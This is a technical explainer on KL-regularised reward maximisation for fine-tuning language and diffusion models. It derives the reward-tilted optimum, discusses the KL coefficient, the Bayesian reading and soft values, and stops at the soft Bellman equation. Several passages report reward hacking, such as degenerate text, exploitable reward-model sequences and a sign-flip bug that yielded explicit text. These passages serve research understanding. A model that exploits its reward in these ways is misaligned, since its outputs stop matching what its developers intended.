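# KL-regularised reward maximisation for fine-tuning generative models, and its solution by weighted maximum likelihood, path consistency learning and PPO

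## Background: generative models as step-by-step decision makers

KL-regularised reward maximisation fine-tunes a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, so that its outputs score highly on a reward function while the model stays close to its original version. The penalty for moving away is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. Researchers now use the same objective for reasoning models, image generators and models that design proteins and DNA. The optimal solution has an exact formula, and several quite different training methods approximate it.

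Here, a generative model is a probability distribution over possible outputs from which a computer can draw samples. The *pretrained model*, written $p_{\text{pre}}$, is the model before fine-tuning; many papers call it the reference policy. In language-model work, "pretrained" usually includes a round of training on example instructions and answers. The model being fine-tuned is $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and it starts out identical to $p_{\text{pre}}$.

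### How the outputs come about

A language model builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual size at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every entry. The software draws one token accordingly, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, until the draw happens to be a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is therefore a product (leaving the prompt out of the notation):

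$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A text whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The model must sample tokens one at a time, but Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a single pass through the network gives all the factors for an existing text. Scoring a text is therefore much faster than generating one.

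A diffusion model works on the whole output at once. Its training data come from a noising process, which takes a real image or molecule and corrupts it a little at a time over $T$ steps until only noise remains. The network learns to undo this. To generate, the software starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies $T$ denoising steps, counting down to the finished sample $x_0$. In the standard form each step is a draw from a normal distribution,

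$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\rho_\theta(x_t, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

where the network supplies the mean $\rho_\theta$ and the step adds some fresh noise of fixed size. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, mostly assume this form, and note that the theory extends easily to discrete data such as DNA letters.

The one real difference between the two kinds of model is that a string of tokens can arise along only one path, whereas an image can arise along infinitely many noise paths. The string's probability is therefore the product above, while the image's is an integral over all its paths, which is intractable in practice. However, each denoising step has an explicit density, whose logarithm is $-\lVert x_{t-1} - \rho_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation,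 identifies this as the key advantage of treating denoising step by step.

### The policy view

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, describes problems in terms of states, actions and transitions. A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Both kinds of model fit this description without modification.

| | Language model | Diffusion model |
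|---|---|---|
| State | prompt plus tokens so far | prompt, step number and current noisy sample |
| Action | the next token | the next, slightly cleaner sample |
| Policy | next-token probabilities | normal distribution around the network's prediction |
| Transition | append the token | the new sample becomes the state |
| Reward | zero until the text ends, then $r(x)$ | zero until the last step, then $r(x_0)$ |

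"Decision" in this setting means no more than a draw from a distribution.

The transition row is where generation is much easier than most reinforcement learning. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat: the state is the room's temperature and the action is to switch the heater on or off, but how fast the room then warms depends on physics that the thermostat neither controls nor knows. A generative model has no such physics. Once the token or the denoised sample is there, the next state follows with certainty, as *DPOK* (2023), an early paper on fine-tuning text-to-image models by reward, already spelled out. All the randomness along a path comes from the model and from the initial noise. One can therefore compare how probable the same path is under two different models just by multiplying the ratios of their step probabilities, and a good deal of the later mathematics rests on this.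 (The property lapses when outside material enters midway, for instance a search result or a user's reply, because nobody knows the probabilities of that material.)

Lambert mostly describes RLHF more coarsely, treating the entire response as one action that ends the episode. The probabilities are the same either way. The coarser description is enough to state the objective, but methods that train individual steps need the step-by-step one.

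### Where the rewards come from

The reward $r(x)$ is a single number for a finished output. In RLHF it comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical model for such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that response 1 beats response 2 to

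$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. These rewards are noisy from the start because human judgements often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, collect agreement rates from the early RLHF studies. In one study, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and in another they agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time.

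For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes training on such verifiable rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning models.

In the sciences, the reward often comes from a simulation or a specialised prediction program. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, mention docking software, which estimates how well a small molecule fits a protein, and structure predictors such as AlphaFold3. Many of these programs contain lookup tables and hard rules, so they have no usable gradient. They can score a molecule but can't show which small change would improve the score. By contrast, when an image generator is trained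 against a neural network's aesthetic score, the gradient can flow from the score back through the generator. The three methods of most interest here (value-weighted maximum likelihood, path consistency learning, and policy gradients such as PPO) need only the reward's value, not its gradient.

### Maximum likelihood, and whose samples to train on

Pretraining fits the model by *maximum likelihood*, without a reward. Given data $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, it adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log p_\theta(x^{(i)})$. For a language model, this means raising the probability of each actual next token. For a diffusion model, the exact likelihood is the intractable integral mentioned above, so practitioners optimise a computable bound on it, in practice by training the network to predict the noise in a corrupted sample.

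Maximum likelihood training uses data from outside the model, such as books, photographs or known proteins, while training on reward can use the model's own outputs. Data are *on-policy* if they come from the current $p_\theta$ and *off-policy* if they come from any other source, including the pretrained model, a human author, or an earlier version of $p_\theta$. Strictly on-policy training is rarer than the literature suggests. Large systems generally sample with one program and compute gradients with another, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. If sampling and training run in parallel, the samples are also some updates out of date.

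Step-by-step training also requires choosing a *roll-in distribution*, from which the partial outputs used in training are sampled. This distribution can differ from that of the current model. Su and colleagues sample some partial outputs from the pretrained model to add variety, and others from a periodically updated copy of the model being trained to stay close to high-reward outputs.

Opinions differ on whether on-policy data is preferable. Su and colleagues attribute narrow exploration to on-policy sampling, because a model that learns only from its own outputs keeps returning to regions it has already visited. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning erased less of a model's earlier skills than supervised training did, because of its on-policy data and not its use of negative feedback. The two findings seem compatible, since staying near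 its current outputs helps a model keep old abilities but is a handicap when good outputs are rare there.

### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of the log-ratio $\log P(x)/Q(x)$ over samples from $P$. This average is a sum for discrete outputs and an integral for continuous ones. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance".

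Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B. The target $P$ gives each probability 0.5, and the model $Q$ gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx -0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.99 \ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.676 - 0.039 = 0.637.$$

The first, with the target in front, is the *forward* KL, and the second, with the trained model in front, is the *reverse* KL. The model almost never produces B, and forward KL penalises this mistake far more than reverse KL does. If B's probability under the model falls to zero, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL only rises to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

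If the target instead gives B a probability of only 0.01 and the model produces it half the time, the two values swap, so forward KL is 0.637 and reverse KL is 1.614. If the target rules out B altogether, reverse KL becomes infinite. Forward KL is therefore large when the model omits something the target contains, and reverse KL is large when the model produces something the target excludes.

Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region of high probability. These labels are easy to overstate, because reverse KL does penalise a model for dropping modes. An output the model never produces adds nothing to the reverse-KL sum, but its probability moves to the remaining outputs and increases their terms. A model that reproduces a fraction $m$ of the target faithfully and drops the rest has a reverse KL of $\ln(1/m)$, which is 0.693 nats for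 keeping half and 4.6 for keeping a hundredth. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models for diversity, notes that the missing outputs add nothing but overlooks the increase in the other terms when it says that the policy "can collapse to a single mode without penalty". The penalty is finite and often tolerable. If the model can represent the target exactly, both directions are minimised at the target. The choice of direction matters when the model cannot represent the target, or when training stops early.

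Maximum likelihood is a forward-KL method. Expanding the logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$ gives a term that does not depend on $\theta$ minus the average log-likelihood of the data, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. Estimating reverse KL requires samples from the trained model, which are always available, whereas estimating forward KL requires samples from the target, which are not available at the start of reward-based fine-tuning.

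### Two jobs for one divergence

KL divergence is used in two ways in this subject, and papers don't always make clear which one they mean. The first is the penalty in the objective, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}})$, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$ or $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$, measures how far the model is from the target $p^*$, the distribution that maximises the objective. Korbak and colleagues state that these are different divergences. Perfect training would reduce the second from a large value to zero, while the penalty would rise from zero to a positive value because the model has moved.

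This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to get more varied outputs by reversing the KL. Reversing the direction of the *penalty* is different from fitting the original target by forward KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that reversing the penalty changes which distribution is optimal, and that the new optimum need not be spread out.

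### Why there is a penalty at all

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward of the model's outputs, which is highest when the model produces only the highest-scoring output. If the best output scores 1, an output that scores 0.99 gets probability zero. With a pass/fail checker, many outputs tie for the top score, so a model that always gives the same correct solution gets the same average reward as one that gives a thousand different correct solutions.

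Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that a better reward function would not fix it. They say that even if $r$ captured human preferences perfectly, we would not want a language model that could produce only a single text. They allow a possible exception for tasks like translation, where perhaps only the best output matters, but respond that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor. This response is persuasive for general-purpose models, but it is less obviously persuasive for a program that needs one good molecule.

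A separate reason for the penalty is that the reward can be wrong. A reward model is trained on fairly ordinary text, and its scores mean little for text that is very different, which optimisation without the penalty tends to produce. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. In molecular design, Su and colleagues include the penalty to keep samples natural. It is less clear how well the penalty protects against this kind of reward hacking.

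The *KL coefficient* $\alpha$ (many language-model papers write $\beta$) is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty by multiplying the divergence from $p_{\text{pre}}$. At $\alpha = 2$, a model with a divergence of one nat scores higher on the penalised objective than the pretrained model only if its average reward is higher by more than two.

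## The objective and the distribution that maximises it

For any distribution $p$ over outputs, the penalised objective is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}).$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make $J(p_\theta)$ large. It is easier to ignore the network at first and find the distribution with the highest $J$ among all possible distributions. With prompts, this is a separate problem for each prompt, and the solution has the same form each time.

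A model with only four outputs is enough to check the formulas by hand. The pretrained model first samples the letter A (probability 0.8) or B (0.2), then the digit 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rewards are 0 for A0 and B0, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for A1 and $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$ for B1, chosen so that their exponentials are whole numbers. The output with the highest reward, B1, starts with the less likely letter, so the expected reward before fine-tuning is only 0.4 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 2.079 = 0.485.

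### Deriving the optimum

The solution is the *reward-tilted distribution*,

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

The *normalising constant* $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the pretrained model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that no other distribution does as well, write out the KL term and collect everything into a single average:

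$$\begin{aligned}
J(p) &= \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[r(x) - \alpha \log \tfrac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\Big] \\
&= -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log \tfrac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} - \tfrac{r(x)}{\alpha}\Big] \\
&= -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log \tfrac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}}\Big] \\
&= -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\log \tfrac{p(x)}{Z\, p^*(x)}\Big] \\
&= \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).
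\end{aligned}$$

The third line moves the reward inside the logarithm, the fourth uses the definition of $p^*$, and the last takes the constant $\log Z$ out of the average.

The term $\alpha \log Z$ is the same for every $p$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique maximiser, with $J(p^*) = \alpha \log Z$. The identity also holds for every distribution that a network can represent, so maximising $J$ over those distributions is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to $p^*$, even if the network cannot represent $p^*$.

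In the example at $\alpha = 1$, the factors $e^{r}$ are 1, 2, 1 and 8. Multiplying them by the pretrained probabilities gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, which add up to $Z = 2.1$. Dividing by $Z$ gives tilted probabilities of 0.190, 0.381, 0.048 and 0.381 for A0, A1, B0 and B1. Expected reward rises from 0.485 to 1.056, with a KL of 0.314 from the pretrained model, so $J = 0.742$, which equals $\ln Z$. The pretrained model has no KL penalty, so its $J$ is its expected reward, 0.485. This is 0.257 below the $J$ of the tilted distribution, and the difference equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, p^*)$.

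Many papers derive $p^*$ by calculus instead. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets the derivative of $J$ to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and then appeals to strict concavity for uniqueness. This derivation is valid, but the identity also shows how far every other distribution falls short. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the equivalent result for step-by-step policies and infers that coming within $\epsilon$ of the best $J$ is the same as matching $p^*$ to within $\epsilon/\alpha$ nats. A model can therefore nearly maximise $J$ and still match $p^*$ poorly when $\alpha$ is small. A shortfall of 0.01 puts it 0.01 nats from $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$, but 1 nat away at $\alpha = 0.01$.

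### When the formula holds

The derivation divides by $\alpha$, so it requires $\alpha > 0$. It also requires that $p$ put no probability where $p_{\text{pre}}$ puts none, since otherwise the KL is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. Any output with zero probability under the pretrained model also has zero probability under the tilted distribution, however large its reward.

Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats from Llama 2-chat, but its expected reward would be only roughly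 0.02 higher.

The last condition is that $Z$ be finite. This holds whenever the reward has an upper limit, as it does with a pass/fail checker. If rewards are unbounded and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, then $Z$ is infinite for every $\alpha$ and there is no optimum. Kwa and colleagues prove that distributions can then reach arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL.

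The construction gives slightly more probability to the extreme tail. Suppose a fraction $1/t^2$ of the pretrained model's outputs score above $t$, so outputs scoring above one million have a total probability of $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-5}$ adds more than 10 to the expected reward and only about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. Going further into the tail increases the reward gained per nat.

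$Z$ is always finite for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, because the model has finitely many possible outputs and one of them has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues note this in a footnote. A few extremely high scores could still dominate $Z$, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The texts' scores under Starling were approximately normal, and a normal distribution has light enough tails for $Z$ to be finite at every $\alpha$.

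### What the KL coefficient does

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two outputs removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(y)} \cdot e^{(r(x) - r(y))/\alpha}.$$

Any constant added to all the rewards also cancels, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. Since only the ratio $r/\alpha$ appears, doubling every reward has the same effect on $p^*$ as halving $\alpha$. Interpreting a value of $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing the scale of the reward.

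Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later RLHF. They rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the pretrained model's outputs, then used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks. Both coefficients tilt the distribution strongly towards high-reward outputs. At 0.1, a reward lead of one standard deviation multiplies an output's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At 0.03, the factor is about $3 \times 10^{14}$.

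For the four-output model, different coefficients give the following optima:

| | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 | Expected reward | KL from $p_{\text{pre}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.485 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 10$ | 0.380 | 0.408 | 0.095 | 0.117 | 0.526 | 0.002 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0.048 | 0.381 | 1.056 | 0.314 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.012 | 0.753 | 1.696 | 1.252 |
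| $\alpha \to 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.079 | 2.303 |

As $\alpha$ grows, $p^*$ approaches the pretrained model. The gain in expected reward shrinks roughly as $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\alpha$, where the variance is over the pretrained model's outputs, and the KL shrinks roughly as $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\alpha^2)$. Liu bounds the pretrained model's shortfall by a multiple of $1/\alpha$ and observes that no data is needed when regularisation is very strong, because the pretrained model is already good enough.

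As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, $p^*$ concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, but the KL stays finite. In the example it cannot exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, because B1 has probability one tenth under the pretrained model. If several outputs tie for the top score, as with a pass/fail checker, the limit is the pretrained model restricted to those outputs, in their original proportions. When $\alpha$ is exactly zero, however, every distribution over the tied outputs is optimal.

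The coefficient also measures how much reward an extra nat of KL adds. Plotted as reward against KL, the optima for different $\alpha$ form a curve, and the slope at each point is that point's $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.640 of reward for 0.938 nats, or 0.68 per nat, and each further nat adds less. One can therefore fix a KL budget instead of a coefficient and look for the $\alpha$ whose optimum has that KL.

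Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments, with targets between 6 and 10 nats. After each batch, their program compared the measured KL with the target and raised or lowered the coefficient by up to 2%. They did so because runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. The formula gives only one KL for each coefficient, so at least some of those runs must have stopped well away from the optimum.

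The formula also gives the result of fine-tuning in rounds. The reference model for the penalty is usually the instruction-tuned one, but Lambert notes that it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If a first round reaches $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$, and a second round with the same reward and coefficient measures its penalty from $p^*$, the second round multiplies by $e^{r}$ again. The result is the optimum for half the coefficient, $\alpha = 0.5$, measured from the original model.

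### From melodies to human feedback

The objective is older than RLHF. Control theorists had studied it under the name *KL control*, in which an agent maximises reward while paying for any divergence from a default policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took a pretrained sequence model as the default. Earlier work had used pretraining mostly to give reinforcement learning a decent start, after which the reward training overwrote what the network had learned from data. *Sequence Tutor* kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and maximised

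$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q$ is the trained model, $p$ is the frozen copy and $c$ is the present $\alpha$. This is $J$ divided by $\alpha$, so it has the same maximiser.

They first applied the method to music, training a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs and then rewarding it for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. Before fine-tuning, 63% of the notes were part of an excessive repetition, and afterwards almost none were. Listeners clearly preferred the fine-tuned melodies. When a comparison model was trained on the rules alone, the frozen network came to assign its notes an average probability of about 0.026, no higher than for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

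A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, went less smoothly. The model at first scored well by repeating a one-letter molecule or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to add penalties for both. The final version produced a higher share of valid molecules (35.8%, up from 30.3%), but they were simpler, and a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon is very common under the pretrained model and that simple strings are more likely to be valid. The KL penalty does not prevent an exploit that already has high probability under the pretrained model.

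Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same objective to chatbots. The rewards came from signs of approval in recorded conversations, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. Because the model could not try out new replies during training, it tended to overrate replies for which it had little data, and the penalty held it to familiar ground. The paper also splits the penalty into two parts with separate jobs:

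$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)] + \mathbb{E}_p[-\log p(x)].$$

The first part rewards outputs to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. The second is the *entropy* of $p$, a measure of how spread out it is. Without the entropy, the objective is the average of a fixed score, so putting all the probability on a single output with the highest score is always optimal. In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, A1 and B1 would tie for the best score, and A0 and B0 would get zero probability.

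Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a large pretrained language model (the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2) and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They moved the coefficient from the reward to the penalty, as later work has also done, and trained with PPO on the modified reward $r(x) - \alpha \log \big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$. They argued that the penalty encourages entropy and keeps the model where the reward model is reliable. In their story-continuation tasks the penalty is also part of the task, since they asked annotators only about style and relied on the penalty for coherence. Without it, the model wrote things like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus also gave gibberish, so the $\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ term matters as well.

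A bug showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty even more clearly. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the model drawn towards natural language. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The text was fluent throughout, because the fluency in $p^*$ comes from the pretrained model, while the reward determines the subject matter.

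The same paper contains an early test of the formula. The researchers replaced the annotators with a sentiment classifier, so that they knew the reward exactly, and estimated the performance of $p^*$ by drawing many continuations from the pretrained model and weighting each by $e^{r/\alpha}$. After two million training samples, PPO was still well below the optimum at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at fairly low KL, because the number of samples reweighting needs grows roughly exponentially with the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, so they couldn't compute $Z$ exactly. This makes $p^*$ hard to use directly despite its simple formula, since one can't readily compute its probabilities or sample from it.

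### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $p^*$ as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The pretrained model is the prior, $e^{r/\alpha}$ is the likelihood, and $p^*$ is the posterior. To make $e^{r/\alpha}$ an actual probability, they imagine a yes/no event, "optimal", whose probability given output $x$ is $e^{r(x)}$ (taking $\alpha = 1$). A probability can't exceed one, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them meets this condition without changing $p^*$.

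In the four-output example, the probabilities of the event are 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1. If we repeatedly draw outputs from the pretrained model and keep each one with its corresponding probability, the outputs we keep follow $p^*$ exactly. We keep about 26% of draws.

How natural this is depends on the reward. If $r(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$ is the pretrained model conditioned on being inoffensive. Bradley–Terry scores also fit fairly well. At $\alpha = 1$, the odds between two outputs under $p^*$ are their pretrained odds multiplied by the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other. If the example's rewards were such scores, annotators would prefer B1 to A1 four times out of five. The pretrained model produces A1 four times as often as B1, so the two would be equally likely under $p^*$. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ counts the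 same evidence twice. A docking score, however, is not the logarithm of any probability, so it is only loosely evidence. Fan therefore uses the terms "generalized Bayes" and "pseudo-likelihood".

The posterior interpretation relies on each next state in generation being fully determined by the current state and the model's choice. Liu explains that when the environment is random, conditioning on a good result changes the probabilities of outside events as well as the model's own choices, so the model plans as though those events will go its way. A model that calls a search engine or talks to a user can't control their replies, so its best achievable policy only approximates the posterior.

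The Bayesian view explains the penalty, which can otherwise look like an ad hoc addition to reward maximisation. *Variational inference* approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. Here $J/\alpha$ is the bound, $\log Z$ is the quantity it bounds, and the gap between them is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The penalty is the part of the bound that contains the prior.

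The view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear but should otherwise behave as before. The right target is the pretrained model's distribution with all texts that contain swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. This corresponds to a reward of zero for clean texts and minus infinity for the others. A developer can approximate this target by fine-tuning, or leave the weights alone and discard any samples that contain swearing. Bad results can come from the wrong target or a poor approximation, and these need different fixes.

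Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the distribution collapse, whereas minimising a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. For example, Generative Distributional Control fits a target by forward KL and gets results comparable to the penalised method. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence rather than the reward maximisation. They add that the modified reward depends on the model being trained, and that there is no reason within reinforcement learning to use such a reward.

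The argument is right about unpenalised reward, but the conclusion seems too strong. Generative Distributional Control still builds the developers' preferences into its target. Penalised rewards were also established in KL control well before anyone applied them to language models, so the complaint applies only to one narrow version of reinforcement learning. And because $J(p)$ and $-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$ differ only by a constant, no experiment could show that a training run was maximising one and not the other. A better argument for the Bayesian view is that it suggests methods that people tend to miss when they think in terms of reward, such as fitting $p^*$ by minimising the forward KL. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) makes the more modest claim that RLHF is a special case of matching a target distribution.

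The 2022 paper notes that its view offers little help in choosing $\alpha$ or other settings. The view also doesn't account for a pattern that Bai and colleagues had found in RLHF experiments, where expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. The tilted distribution may partly explain this pattern. If the pretrained model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\alpha$ at a KL of $\sigma^2/2\alpha^2$, so the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The Starling scores that Kwa and colleagues plotted were close to normal. This relationship would explain the pattern if a model in training passes close to the optima for smaller and smaller $\alpha$, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

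## From whole outputs to single steps: soft values

The formula for $p^*$ gives the probability of a finished output, but a model generates one token or one denoised sample at a time. Sampling from $p^*$ therefore requires a rule for each step. The reward arrives only at the end, so the right change to an early step depends on which outputs the later steps are likely to produce.

A generation passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, where $s_N$ is the finished output $x$. For a language model, $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_k$ includes the first $k$ tokens. For a diffusion model, $s_1$ is the starting noise, so drawing it counts as a step, and the later states are successively cleaner samples. In the four-output example, $s_1$ is the letter and $s_2$ is the letter with its digit.

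### The soft value of a partial output

The *soft value* of a partial output $s$ is

$$v(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{pre}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\alpha} \,\big|\, s\big],$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the pretrained model might complete $s$. A finished output has nothing left to complete, so $v(x) = r(x)$. At the start the average runs over all outputs, so $v(s_0) = \alpha \log Z$.

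In the example at $\alpha = 1$, the letter A leads to $e^r = 1$ or $2$ with equal probability, so $v(A) = \ln 1.5 = 0.405$. B leads to $1$ or $8$ with equal probability, so $v(B) = \ln 4.5 = 1.504$. The plain average rewards are lower, at 0.347 for A and 1.040 for B.

The soft value of $s$ is the highest penalised reward that any way of completing $s$ can achieve, which follows from applying the previous section's derivation to the completions of $s$ alone. It is never below the average reward, because the average is what the pretrained model achieves when it completes $s$, with no KL penalty. After B, the best way of completing the output chooses the digit 1 with probability 8/9. Its expected reward is 1.848 and its KL penalty is 0.344, so its penalised reward is 1.504.

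The difference is greatest when a high reward is possible but unlikely. Suppose one partial output leads to a reward of 10 with probability 1% and otherwise to a reward of 0, while another always leads to a reward of 1. The average rewards are 0.1 and 1, but at $\alpha = 1$ the soft values are 5.4 and 1. Fine-tuning can make the rare ending common, and the gain in reward far outweighs the penalty. When $\alpha$ is large, the penalty for such a change exceeds the gain, and the soft value is only about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\alpha)$ above the average reward. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward reachable from $s$.

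For some rewards, $e^{v(s)/\alpha}$ is a probability. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where $r(x)$ is the log probability that $x$ belongs to some class. At $\alpha = 1$, $e^{v(s)}$ is then the probability that the pretrained model's completion of $s$ will belong to the class. For the chatbot that must never swear, $e^{v(s)/\alpha}$ is the probability that the pretrained model would finish the text without swearing.

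### The soft Bellman equation

One can average over completions in two stages, first over what follows the next state and then over the next state itself. This gives a recursion known as the *soft Bellman equation*:

$$e^{v(s)/\alpha} = \sum_{s'} p_{\text{pre}}(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')/\alpha}.$$

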